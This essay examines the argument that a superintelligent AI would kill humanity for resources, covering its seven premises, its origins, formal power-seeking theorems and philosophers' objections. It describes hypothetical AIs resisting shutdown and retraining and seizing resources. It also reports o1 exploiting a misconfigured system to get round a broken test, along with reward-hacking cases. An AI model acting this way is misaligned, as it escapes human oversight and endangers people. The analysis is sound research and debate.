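# Would advanced AI kill humanity for resources? The argument and the objections to it

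## What is the argument that AI would kill everyone for resources?

Some researchers believe that if people build AI systems far more capable than humans, those systems will end up killing everyone. In the best-known version of the argument, more energy, matter and land would help an AI reach its goal, whatever that goal is. People need the same resources to live. If an AI could take all of these resources, had no further use for human workers and did not care whether people lived, it would do so, and everyone would die even though the AI bore them no malice.

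A few terms recur in this debate. Superintelligence is AI that is far better than people at every useful mental task, including planning, science and persuasion. Misaligned AI is AI whose goals or behaviour differ from what its makers intended. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake.

### The seven premises

Taken apart, the argument has seven premises, and it needs all of them.

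1. *Capability*: people build AI far more capable than themselves. Everything else describes what such a machine would do, so if nobody ever builds one, what remains is the more familiar list of harms from weaker AI.
2. *Drive*: more resources always serve the AI's goals. This premise carries the machine from the data centre out to the farmland, and an AI that could have enough would stop somewhere, possibly a long way short of anything people need.
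3. *Indifference*: those goals give people little or no weight. An AI that did give them weight would count their deaths as a loss and plan around them, however useful the land.
4. *Control*: the AI can take power from people. Wanting the whole Earth is fairly harmless in a machine that people can switch off, so without this premise the story ends in a shutdown and an incident report.
5. *Independence*: the AI stops needing human labour. A machine that killed the people who make its chips and run its power stations would soon go dark, and if it never escapes that dependence it has to keep at least some of them alive.
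6. *Conflict*: the AI's expansion destroys what people live on. If it could grow on rock and sunlight that nobody is using, people might lose the rest of the universe and keep their planet.
7. *No reprieve*: nothing gives the AI enough reason to spare them. One adequate reason would do, whether profit from trade, caution about other powerful beings or some faint leftover sympathy, and people would then survive even with the other six premises true.

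Small doubts about each of the seven premises add up. Someone who gave each premise a 90% probability, and treated them as independent, would give the conclusion a probability of 0.9 to the seventh power, or about 48%. But the premises aren't really independent. A machine that easily met the capability premise could probably meet the control and independence premises too, and that kind of overlap raises the figure, to at most 90%. A false premise would rule out one route to extinction, but it wouldn't make people safe. An AI might still kill people in a war, for example, even if the conflict premise were false.

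### Takeover, disempowerment and extinction

An AI takeover happens when misaligned AI systems gain effectively all power without human consent. Disempowerment is humanity's lasting loss of the ability to decide its own future, whether or not people die. Extinction is the death of every human. The premises of capability, drive, indifference and control are enough for a takeover, and probably for disempowerment. Mass death also requires the other three premises, and extinction requires something further, because a catastrophe that killed 99% of people would leave roughly eighty million alive.

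The phrase "existential risk" covers more than human extinction. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who made it famous, counts as an existential catastrophe the extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life and anything else that would "permanently and drastically destroy its potential for future desirable development". On that definition, a world in which machines decide everything and people live comfortably on a reserve could qualify, even if nobody had been killed.

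Two people who both take the danger seriously have discussed how much it matters whether an AI that takes over also kills everyone. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California, wrote a short post called *But why would the AI kill us?* The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano replied that a takeover was reasonably likely to involve billions of deaths, but that the chance was nearer 50% than 99%. Soares answered that he wasn't confidently ruling out a small human future, perhaps on a spare asteroid or in an alien zoo, but that this mattered little to him compared with the loss of the reachable universe. Another commenter objected that most people care far more about whether they and their families get killed than about who ends up with the galaxies. That seems right, and it is a good reason to treat the death toll and who is in charge as separate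 questions.

In this argument, an AI might kill people either as a side effect or deliberately. Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that when an AI doesn't care about people and uses the world's resources for its own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect". *The Problem*, MIRI's long public statement of its case, describes both possibilities. An AI might use up what people depend on, including air, sunlight and their own bodies, or its self-copying machinery might give off so much heat and waste that the Earth became uninhabitable within months. It might also kill people deliberately to get rid of competitors, because people who have built one superintelligence could build a second one with different goals.

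An objection to one version of the argument can leave the other unanswered. If people could never threaten such a machine, that answers the claim that it would kill them deliberately, but its heat and waste could still kill them. The objection that space holds vastly more energy than the Earth addresses the heat and waste but not the deliberate killing.

### Where the argument came from

The British mathematician I. J. Good made part of this argument in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959). He predicted that a machine good enough to design a better machine would set off an "explosion", after which people would hand all the problems of science and technology over to machines. He thought the result would be either a utopia or "the extermination of the human race", and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. He sounded more impatient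 than afraid in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which began with the claim that human survival depended on building such a machine early.

Good doesn't mention resources in those passages. Steve Omohundro introduced the argument about resources at a conference in March 2008, where he explained why a chess robot could be dangerous. In the transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the robot resists being unplugged because it can't win games without power. It also steals, and breaks into other computers to copy itself. Omohundro said it behaves "like a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". He called such tendencies basic AI drives, and included a drive to acquire space, time, matter and free energy, because having more of them helps with almost any goal.

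In a widely quoted line from his chapter in the Oxford University Press volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) wrote that the AI neither hates nor loves people, who are "made out of atoms which it can use for something else". People who quote the line often leave out its context. Yudkowsky was describing an AI that already had molecular nanotechnology and could rearrange the matter of the solar system. He took the AI's capability, control and independence for granted, and his point was about its indifference.

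*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gives the argument a philosophical basis in two theses. The first is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so a brilliant machine might want only to calculate more decimals of pi. The second, instrumental convergence, is that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means, such as survival and resources. Bostrom notes the threat to people in a footnote: "Human beings might constitute potential threats; they certainly constitute physical resources."

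Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* developed the idea into a full argument, which John Danaher set out as numbered steps on his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions (2014). The first superintelligence might gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. Its goals could be anything, but it would probably seek unlimited resources. People are made of useful resources and depend on many more. So it could have both the power and a reason to do things that lead to human extinction.

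Unlike the seven premises, that list has no separate step for independence or for a reprieve, and "its goals could be anything" shows that indifference is possible but not that it is likely. The conclusion is therefore only that the outcome "could" happen. Danaher still found the argument highly speculative, with some "pretty wild assumptions".

In an interview with Kathleen Miles, *AI Could Doom The Human Race Within A Century, Oxford Professor Says*, Bostrom called the catastrophic outcome the more likely one. He also guessed that about six people in the world were working full time on how to control such a machine.

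### From one sentence to a book

On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists alive, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but not Meta's leaders.

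The sentence is good evidence that many experts take the possibility of extinction seriously, but weak evidence for the resource argument in particular. It gives no mechanism, and a person could sign it while worrying mainly about terrorists with an AI-designed virus.

Yudkowsky and Soares stated the conclusion without qualification in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All* (2025). *The Problem* presents much of the same material more briefly. MIRI published it on its website in February 2025 and on the forum LessWrong that August.

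MIRI's argument starts with the claim that AI will not stall at human level. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and developers can sometimes give an AI ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips. MIRI also argues that an AI able to finish long, difficult projects in a world full of surprises has to keep pursuing its goal despite obstacles. It compares such an AI to Stockfish, a chess program that never lets up against an opponent and replans as soon as a move is blocked. A similar machine operating in the real world would treat being shut down or retrained as another obstacle.

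MIRI then argues that developers cannot choose an AI's goal. They train neural networks rather than write them line by line, and training tends to produce a rough proxy for the goal they wanted. MIRI's example is evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but produced a taste for junk food. The AI would therefore pursue something its makers never intended, and people would be in the way.

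To judge whether an AI could win against humanity, MIRI asks readers to picture it as at least equal to a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times human speed, or about two hundred years of thinking a week. MIRI concedes that experiments take time, so inventions would not arrive ten thousand times faster.

MIRI's *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats* concludes from this argument that extinction is the "default consequence" of superintelligence. The institute's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% if governments do not step in soon, and they want a worldwide halt to superintelligence development.

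MIRI argues at length for capability and for indifference, but much less for the last premise. *The Problem* has a few paragraphs on why an AI would not keep people around as trading partners. The book discusses a few similar hopes, and its online supplement, *Resources for Chapter 5*, lists among them that a clever enough AI would discover morality, or would leave people alone because the universe is big. An AI might also spare people if it cared about them a tiny bit, but Soares says in his post that he won't argue that point in depth. He thinks instilling even a tiny bit of care is almost as hard as the entire alignment problem, the problem of getting an AI to have the goals its makers intend. Christiano replied that this is the crux, since sparing people would take so little of a superintelligence's resources that even a very weak preference for doing so could be enough.

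### Who believes it now

MIRI remains the argument's firmest defender. Christiano accepts much of MIRI's reasoning but not its conclusion. He thinks a takeover could well kill billions, but he considers it less likely that an indifferent AI would kill people for resources than that they would die in a war between AI systems, during a takeover by fairly weak AI, or because an AI has some preference that their survival would frustrate.

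Other critics reject more of the argument. The AI pioneer Yann LeCun expects capabilities to arrive gradually and spread quickly through the industry, with countermeasures appearing along the way, so that no single system gets a lasting lead. Of the seven premises, he mostly rejects the one about control. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy takes nearly the opposite view, that permanent control of a superintelligence is as impossible as a perpetual motion machine.

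*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) compared those two as part of a study of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. Both men consider extinction unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now. They disagree about how fast capability will grow and whether people could recover from a failure. The researchers identified 209 conclusions about existential risk from AI, of which 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. When they paired pessimistic conclusions with optimistic ones, 82% of the pairs were direct contradictions, compared with 37% for AI and jobs. One podcast's guests are not a representative sample of expert opinion, and "existential risk" covers more than the resource argument. Still, the results suggest that the disagreement is mainly about forecasts and causes, which evidence could in principle settle, and much less about values.

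The argument has also spread well beyond specialists. Kraus (2025) reviewed the book for Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. In September 2026, Scripps News ran Brown's (2026) *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, about people in the AI industry who say the technology could exterminate humanity within the decade. A San Diego television station carried the piece on its website.

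No one has built a superintelligence as of December 2026, but AI systems do take on work that until recently needed trained people. In the podcast study, for example, Koçak and colleagues had a group of language models extract 1,943 conclusions from the interviews, supply premises that the speakers had left unsaid, and compare more than 12,000 pairs of arguments. Two human coders checked the extracted arguments for thirty of the speakers. No AI system can yet keep itself going without people, who still build the data centres, make the chips and run the power grid.

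## Why would an AI seek ever more resources?

The drive premise requires an AI that goes on seeking energy, matter and computing power long after it has enough to keep itself running. Its defenders derive this drive from instrumental convergence and don't assume that anyone would build it in on purpose. Omohundro and Bostrom each listed the means that, on this view, almost any advanced AI would seek.

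### Omohundro's list and Bostrom's

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) used "drives" to mean "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". The drives he listed would lead an advanced AI to try to understand and improve itself, make its choices consistent, protect its goals from alteration and its measure of success from corruption, defend itself from harm, and acquire resources and use them efficiently.

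The reasoning behind each item is short. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, says his nine-year-old nephew could explain to friends why a robot that wants to play chess should avoid being switched off, while members of his lecture audiences stood up red in the face to dispute it. Similar reasoning applies to resources. The chess robot in *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) needs computing power to run its algorithms and could use money for chess books and tutors. To explain why an agent would protect its goals, Omohundro imagined a book-loving agent that a malicious arsonist talks into burning books. After the change, the agent would work against everything it now values, so it has a reason to prevent the change.

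Bostrom's list has five items: preserving oneself, keeping one's final goals intact, becoming more intelligent, improving technology, and acquiring resources. He avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an urge, and a person can have good reasons to file a tax return without feeling any urge to do it. He also hedges more than people who cite him tend to. He says an agent might not find new resources worth the effort if it had no easy way to reach them, or if rivals had already divided up the world before it arrived.

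Omohundro and Bostrom both picture the AI as something close to a maximiser of expected utility, an agent that scores every outcome and picks the action with the best average score. Omohundro argued that AIs would end up that way. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, wasting time and fuel, and he thought a self-improving AI would find and remove such flaws in itself. Bostrom pointed out that an agent loses little by keeping its inconsistencies if it doesn't expect to meet anyone clever enough to exploit them. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is also sceptical of this kind of argument, but assumes expected utility maximisation because it is standard in the field. The formal results below depend heavily on that assumption.

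### A world divided into regions

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) tried to express this intuition mathematically. Their agent acts in a universe of separate regions. At each step it divides its resources among the regions, and what it can do in a region depends on the resources it has put there. Some actions use up resources and others produce more. The agent scores the final state of each region and tries to maximize the total. It is indifferent to a region whose score stays the same whatever happens there. The question is whether the agent would leave such a region alone if people lived in it.

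Benson-Tilsen and Soares define a "cheap lunch" as a plan that returns whatever resources it borrows. Their example is solar panels, which take energy to make and return it later. If the human region offers a cheap lunch that doesn't interfere with the agent's best plan elsewhere, then at least one of the agent's best plans includes it, though another might not. But if the extra resources would let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them, every best plan includes taking them.

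A further theorem covers an agent that cares somewhat about the region. Every best plan still involves harvesting the region if the agent's gain elsewhere is greater than the most that events in the region could change its score. An agent that stood to gain 10 elsewhere would harvest the human region if events there could change its score by at most 4. If they could change it by up to 12, the theorem would no longer apply and the region might be safe.

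Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a toy world, the Bit Universe, in which each region is a row of cells that are 0, 1 or scrambled. Burning a cell scrambles it permanently and yields one unit of energy, and switching a cell between 0 and 1 uses one unit. The agent wants as many 1s as possible in every region except one, to which it is indifferent. If the other regions start with enough 0s, it burns every cell in that one region, or all but one. An agent that does care about the region turns what cells it can to 1 and burns the rest, which would still harm any inhabitants who wanted their cells unchanged.

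The theorems are easy to prove, as Benson-Tilsen and Soares say, and are mainly useful for identifying what an objector has to show. The objector must show either that harvesting the region where humans live would use more resources than it yields, or that the agent cares enough about what happens there to leave it alone. Pointing out that there is plenty of energy elsewhere isn't enough, because an agent that can take both will do so.

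The model has limits, though. In it, resources can only widen the agent's choices, so owning them never has a downside. The agent is also separate from the world it acts on and maximises perfectly. Benson-Tilsen and Soares concede that perfect maximisation is impossible in any realistic setting, and that their model can't be used to predict when a more limited agent would start to behave this way. Tarsney adds that a result that depends on such specific assumptions about the environment can give only limited support to a thesis about a wide range of situations.

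### Counting end states

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) examines how many of the goals an agent might have are best served by keeping its options open. It represents the world as a finite network of states. A goal is a reward function, which assigns a number to each state, and the agent acts to collect as much reward as possible.

A small case shows how the reasoning works. An AI has one choice to make. One option leads to shutdown, a state it can never leave. The other leaves *n* different end states open, and the AI can reach any of them and stay there. It cares only about where it ends up. Since nobody knows its goal, draw a reward for each of the *n* + 1 end states independently from the same continuous distribution. No state has any advantage over the others, so each has the same chance, 1/(*n* + 1), of getting the highest reward. The chance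 that the best state lies among the *n*, and that the AI should therefore avoid shutdown, is

*n*/(*n* + 1).

The chance that the AI avoids shutdown is 50% if there is one alternative, 75% if there are three, 90% if there are nine, and 99.9% if there are 999. This doesn't require the AI to have a survival instinct or fear death.

The theorem itself doesn't require rewards to be independent. Any three different rewards, say 1, 2 and 3, can be arranged among shutdown and two other end states in six ways, and shutdown gets the highest reward in only two of them. Turner and colleagues proved a general version of this for agents that care about their average reward over the long run. If one option leads to a larger set of long-run outcomes than another, and the larger set contains a relabelled copy of the smaller one, then at least as many arrangements favour the larger set as the smaller. In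 their paper, "most goals" means most arrangements in this sense. In Pac-Man, for example, being caught by a ghost leads to a single frozen screen, while staying alive keeps thousands of outcomes open. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though most of them look nothing like the game's actual score.

Keeping options open can be harmless. Turner and colleagues also describe a robot crossing a room that contains a vase. Under most reward functions, the robot does better if it doesn't smash the vase straight away, because the damage is irreversible.

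The theorem shows much less about systems that companies train. It describes agents that act perfectly in a finite model, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that even superhuman trained systems are rarely perfect in complicated environments. Developers also train a system towards some goals and away from others, however badly, rather than choosing its goals at random. And an AI that avoids shutdown doesn't necessarily take resources from anyone. Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but they say they don't yet formally understand when seeking power in their sense would disempower anyone else.

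Researchers have since tried to apply the theory to trained agents as well as perfect ones. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends it to learned behaviour. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) reviews this work, including a 2023 argument by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar. Krakovna and Kramar consider all the goals an agent could have learned that fit its training, and conclude that the agent would probably avoid shutdown in a new situation. Clark points out that their argument is theoretical, not experimental, and assumes that training leaves the agent with such a goal. He considers it an open question whether today's leading systems internally represent shutdown as undesirable at all.

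### From useful to catastrophic

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks the usual argument conflates three claims (*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, 2026). He writes about power, and resources are one form of it.

1. *Usefulness*: power would help an agent achieve its goals, for a wide range of goals.
2. *Pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents would therefore pursue power.
3. *Catastrophe*: they would pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

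The fact that more resources would be useful to an AI doesn't show that it would seek them, because agents have more than one goal. Money would help with many things Thorstad wants, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Anyone who argues that an AI would seek resources because they are useful has to show that it has no such competing concerns, or only weak ones.

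Showing that an agent would pursue power doesn't show that it would cause a catastrophe, because that also depends on how much power it wants and what it would do to get it. Thorstad uses himself as an example: he very much hopes to be paid every month. But few people who want a salary would rob a bank to increase their income, and fewer still want to rule the world. He says this is partly because they expect to fail, but also because most people find the prospect rather unappealing.

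He then argues that Turner and colleagues' theorem doesn't supply what is missing. First, he says, avoiding shutdown matters mainly if an AI is already doing something disastrous and people want to stop it, and the theorem doesn't show that an AI would do anything disastrous. "Power" in the theorem means only being well placed to achieve one's goals, whatever they are, so an AI that wanted to save the whales would also seek power in that sense.

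He also proposes replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the AI can move around in but never leave, and where it only does harmless things like counting sheep. If nine end states lie outside Dreamland and ninety inside it, the same counting gives a 91% chance that the best one is inside. Someone who trusts the counting has to accept that most AIs would go in and stay there, which would make the danger easy to fix. The alternative is to say that a sensible AI would see little difference between one way of counting sheep and another. Thorstad has a lot of sympathy for that reply, but it means that the number of states is a poor guide to behaviour, and the conclusion about shutdown depended on that number.

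His remaining objection is to the shuffling. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping the values he puts on those two outcomes would make him a robber, but that doesn't mean it is just luck that he isn't one. Adding other crimes he could commit against her, such as blackmail or murder, increases the number of arrangements that favour crime without making him much more likely to have turned out a criminal. Similarly, he argues, a superintelligence with a good capacity for moral learning and reasonable training wouldn't be merely lucky to have decent values.

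Dreamland seriously weakens the counting argument. It does less to weaken Omohundro's original argument, which doesn't rely on counting. That argument is that energy is useful for both playing chess and saving whales because both activities take energy. The old-lady objection assumes that training will get an AI's values at least roughly right, as upbringing did for Thorstad. People who fear faulty training reject that assumption, and theorems about shuffled rewards can't settle the disagreement because Turner and colleagues' model doesn't include training.

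### A bias or a guarantee?

Another philosopher, J. Dmitri Gallow, asked what an agent would do if its desires really were random. Clark reports that Gallow found no guarantees, only biases towards keeping its desires unchanged and towards "choices which afford more choices later on". Gallow found no bias towards survival, and concludes that nobody should give better than even odds that such an agent would act to promote its own survival. Thorstad adds that, on Gallow's view, disempowering humans might even reduce an AI's options, because it would have fewer agents to interact with.

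Even odds are far below the 99.9% in the small case above, so the result depends heavily on how one sets up the problem. Tarsney gets a result more favourable to survival by assuming that an AI that stays on can always do nothing, which would lead to the same outcome as if it had been off. Survival then never leaves the AI worse off and usually leaves it better off. He calls this assumption an idealisation, and it is a fairly large one, because an AI that has fought off its operators can no longer bring about the future in which it let them shut it down.

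Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, set Gallow's objection aside because his paper deals mostly with single decisions, and they expect dangerous behaviour to emerge over a series of them. Clark has a different reply, which doesn't involve random desires. If a goal takes the AI a year of work, switching the AI off in March makes success less likely, whatever the goal is. He accepts that this gives the AI an incentive to avoid being switched off but doesn't show how strong the incentive is. Knowing that the incentive exists isn't enough to predict what the AI will do.

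Tarsney's results help show when a bias becomes a near-certainty. He measures an agent's power by the range of prospects it can bring about, where a prospect is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. If one choice offers everything another does and something extra, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to take it, though the extra may be of no use to it. If the choice widens the agent's prospects in every direction, so that it could do a bit better at any goal, the agent will almost certainly take it, and will even run a small risk to get it.

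Money, energy and computing power are close to that second, all-purpose kind of resource, though Tarsney says the fit takes "quite a bit of idealization". Most real choices open some possibilities and close others. He proves that in many such cases, no ranking of an agent's options by power can predict what it will do unless we know something about its goals. He identifies one exception, an agent with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. So the thesis is most informative about a superintelligence that could take everything, and much vaguer about the weaker systems that researchers can observe.

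### Could an AI be content with little?

Even if resources are useful for almost any goal, an AI might eventually have enough. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky considers why we should expect a superintelligence to want all the sunlight when it could take a few gigawatts and stop.

Yudkowsky's quick answer is that if OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, OpenAI would call it a failure and build another one. His longer answer is that training an AI to solve hard problems also trains it not to give up. His example is OpenAI's model o1. In a hacking test, o1 was supposed to break into a piece of software, but a fault in the test kept the software from starting. The model scanned the network, found a misconfigured control system, and used it to start a fresh copy of the target with an instruction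 to print the secret text it was looking for. Training had rewarded chains of reasoning that ended in correct answers, and in the process o1 had learned to notice mistakes, back up and try another way. He argues that an AI that can cure cancer will need much more of this persistence.

That is good evidence that training for hard problems produces persistence, but weaker evidence that it produces an unlimited desire for resources. Getting the secret text was o1's assigned task, and OpenAI's account doesn't report it gathering more machines after it succeeded. A customer who wants a cure for cancer needs an AI that won't give up, but has no use for one that keeps expanding its laboratories after the cure works. Yudkowsky replies that doing more will always bring a little more profit. That may well be true for the company, but the AI's own goal could still be one it can complete.

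#### Good enough

In 1956 Herbert Simon suggested designing agents that "satisfice", which means accepting any plan that clears some threshold instead of searching for the best one. Yudkowsky objects that building a maximiser also clears the threshold. He says that if a very lazy person could make hard-working genies, making them might be the laziest thing to do. Benson-Tilsen and Soares have the same worry.

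The objection is strongest when the task is hard. An AI that needs 32 paperclips can bend some wire, which is much easier than designing a successor. An AI that has to end cancer may find that the easiest plan is to build a more ambitious AI to do it, and its threshold gives it no reason to avoid that plan. So satisficing doesn't make an AI safe by itself. But Yudkowsky has shown only that a satisficing AI might build one that always seeks more. How often it would do so depends on how it chooses among acceptable plans.

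#### Goals with a limit

The example of the 32 paperclips comes from a footote by Bostrom. He points out that a maximiser with even this modest goal could go on acquiring resources indefinitely, because after making the paperclips it could keep recounting them, becoming slightly more certain of success each time. It would continue as long as checking had no downside and it had nothing better to do.

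But an AI with a limited goal may have little to gain from more resources. If success scores 1 and failure scores 0, an AI that is already 99.99% sure it has succeeded can raise its expected score by at most 0.0001, even with all the matter in the universe. Under Benson-Tilsen and Soares's theorem, the AI is certain to harvest the human region only if the gain exceeds the value it places on that region. Here, the theorem would not apply if the AI gave people more than one ten-thousandth of the weight it gives its paperclip goal. An AI that wanted as many paperclips as possible would have far more to gain, so it would take far more concern for people to hold it back. Limited goals therefore make restraint easier, but they don't help if the AI gives people no weight at all.

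A goal limited in space is less reassuring. Bostrom notes that an AI that cared only about one small region could still use resources from everywhere else to find better ways to run that region and to build stronger defences around it.

#### Goals with a deadline

Short-sightedness makes more of a difference. In the small case above, an AI that cared only about the very next step would compare just the one state that follows each option. With rewards drawn in the same way, it would have even odds of avoiding shutdown, however many end states lay further on. Turner and colleagues make a similar observation about their own example. But Bostrom argues that an agent that merely discounts the future at a steady rate would still keep expanding, because it discounts the later costs of expansion along with the later benefits.

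Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung contrast the goal "have fun tonight" with "maximize pleasure", which has no limit in time or space. Extreme amounts of resources would help a lot with the second goal but little with the first. Both authors expect developers to have strong incentives to build AIs with open-ended goals. Companies do seem likely to want AIs that can run long projects, but even a ten-year project ends. Someone would still have to show that training AIs for long tasks tends to produce goals with no end.

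Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also answer the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin, who argues that extreme amounts of power generally don't serve a goal better than moderate amounts, and that seizing them has downsides. They reply that a sufficiently superior AI would find it easy to disempower humanity, so the downsides would be small. They also argue that having better, more specialised ways to reach its goal wouldn't stop an AI from seeking power as well, just as people who need water more urgently than exercise still do both.

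#### One goal among many

Yudkowsky imagines training producing an AI with a tangle of perhaps a hundred goals rather than a single neat one. He argues that goals about the whole world are simpler than goals with added limits on their scope, so at least one of the hundred will probably be a goal that the AI can always satisfy a little better with a little more energy. He thinks that one goal is enough to make the AI want the Sun's entire output.

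One insatiable desire is enough to make an AI seek ever more resources if none of its other desires oppose this. Thorstad wants money, but his other desires keep him out of the bank. An AI with more desires is more likely to have an insatiable one, but it is also more likely to value something that expansion would damage. What the AI does depends on how strong each desire is and whether any of them concern people, so we can't predict its behavior from the drive premise alone.

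An AI might also have no overall goal. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider one that runs on competing habits, each triggered by particular circumstances. They reply that a highly capable AI will almost certainly be able to plan, because planning is so useful, and that an AI that plans will notice what resources are good for. Even the habits might include grabbing power, if training selected them because they worked. Clark mentions the philosopher Elliott Thornley's proposal to deliberately build AIs that leave some pairs of outcomes unranked. Such an AI has no single score to maximise, so Clark's version of the argument doesn't apply to it. Omohundro's definition of a drive allows for this, since it covers only tendencies that nobody has counteracted.

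Present behaviour may not reveal much about which kind of AI people have built. Yudkowsky gives the example of an easygoing friend who seems to have no wish to run the universe, but has never been offered the chance. He also argues that it isn't enough for most AIs to be easygoing. If OpenAI stopped at a contented one, Meta or one of a dozen start-ups would keep building AIs, just as some people retire after their first million but Elon Musk did not. This makes the drive premise easier to satisfy, since a single AI with limitless goals would be enough, but it makes the control premise harder to satisfy, because that AI would have to prevail over all the contented ones as well as people.

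## Why might its goals give no weight to human life?

An AI that wanted the Sun's entire output might still not take it all if it cared enough about people. Defenders of the indifference premise argue that a very intelligent machine could have goals that give no weight to human life, and that today's training methods could easily produce such a machine.

### Could a brilliant machine have a pointless goal?

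The orthogonality thesis is Bostrom's name for his claim that a very intelligent machine could have almost any final goal. He defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A machine could have all these skills and no goal except making paperclips. It could even know that people consider this goal silly and still pursue it. Bostrom thinks the thesis holds even if some moral beliefs motivate everyone who has them, because a machine might plan very well without forming those beliefs, or might have other desires that outweigh that motivation.

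The orthogonality thesis is only about what is possible. Bostrom thought people could partly predict an AI's motives, for example if its designers knew how to give it a particular goal, or if they copied it from a human brain and it inherited human motives. A language model isn't a copy of a brain, but it learns from a vast amount of human writing, so it may pick up something of what people care about. If the thesis is true, nobody can count on a machine being kind just because it is clever, and how likely it is to be indifferent to human life depends on its training.

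The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021) that the argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that AI could escape human control requires general intelligence, the flexible kind that people have, which includes the ability to question whether a goal is worth pursuing. Orthogonality requires only instrumental intelligence, the skill of reaching whatever goal one has. A machine with general intelligence might reconsider its goal of making paperclips, and a machine without it might not be able to outwit humanity. If each premise is true only in its own sense of the word, the conclusion doesn't follow from them. Müller and Cannon still think that badly designed or badly used instrumental AI could do very serious damage.

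Their objection depends on how reflection would change a machine's goals. Anyone who asks whether a goal is worth pursuing has to judge it by some standard, and an agent whose only goal is to make paperclips would presumably judge it by the number of paperclips. People do give up goals after thinking about them, but often because those goals clash with something else they care about. A machine with no concern for people would not have that reason to give up a goal that harms them. Some philosophers believe that moral reasons motivate any mind that properly understands them, and they will side with Müller and Cannon. For everyone else, it's hard to see why the skill at science, strategy and persuasion needed to take power would also make a machine decent.

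### How training can produce the wrong goal

Developers train a neural network by rewarding some kinds of behaviour and adjusting the network to produce more of them. Researchers have described two ways this goes wrong, and Thorstad gives examples of both.

In reward misspecification, developers reward the wrong thing. One team rewarded an agent in a simulated garden for seeing as few dry tomatoes as possible. The agent learned to put a bucket over its head, after which it saw no dry tomatoes and stopped watering.

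In goal misgeneralisation, developers reward the right thing, but the agent learns a different goal that happened to coincide with it during training. For example, one agent that learned to open chests with keys also came to value collecting keys. In a new setting with plenty of keys, it gathered them and ignored the chests.

Neither agent's goal was to harm tomatoes or avoid chests. People who accept the indifference premise expect human welfare to drop out of a powerful AI's goals in the same way, either because the reward only roughly measured human welfare or because serving people was only a good way to earn reward.

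Thorstad agrees that some of this will happen, but asks how bad it would be. An AI that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but nobody would need to worry about it. He describes two kinds of misalignment that would be severe enough to worry about. An AI might place far too little weight on some forms of human disempowerment, or it might give people a reasonable weight but value something else so much that a large amount of it would outweigh them. Suppose an AI valued humanity's survival at 1,000 points and each extra star it could use at one point. It would give up 900 stars to spare humanity, but not 1,100. The second kind is easy to overlook because such an AI would behave well until the stakes were very large.

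### Do language models already know better?

The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined asking a superintelligence to cure cancer as quickly as possible. The AI reads all the medical literature within hours. Within weeks it has given every living person several tumours, because this is the fastest way to run the trials.

Thorstad thinks this story is a poor model of the systems people now build. It would make sense if programmers had to write a goal into a machine as a single crude instruction. He argues that language models consistently show a high degree of moral understanding and are much less likely to exploit a badly worded request. He asked GPT-4o, which he calls far from the best model available, what it would do as a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It listed sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would consider infecting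 everyone with tumours, it refused and said its goal would be to save lives and end suffering without causing needless harm. It also explained why hoarding keys would be a mistake in a game that gives points for opening chests.

He makes a similar point about misgeneralisation. The agent that hoarded keys was a very simple system trained on one small game. Text about nearly every area of human knowledge covers far more situations, so he expects a model trained on it to encounter fewer that are unlike its training data. He says no known example comes close to the degree of misgeneralisation that would make an AI disempower humanity.

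This is a good argument against taking the cancer story literally. A superintelligence that kills people because it misunderstood the request is no longer very plausible. But the test is weak evidence about what a model would do. GPT-4o only had to answer a question. It had no laboratory and nothing to gain from the tumours, and its developers had trained it to give answers that people approve of. A model would have refused whether it cared about people or had only learned what they like to hear.

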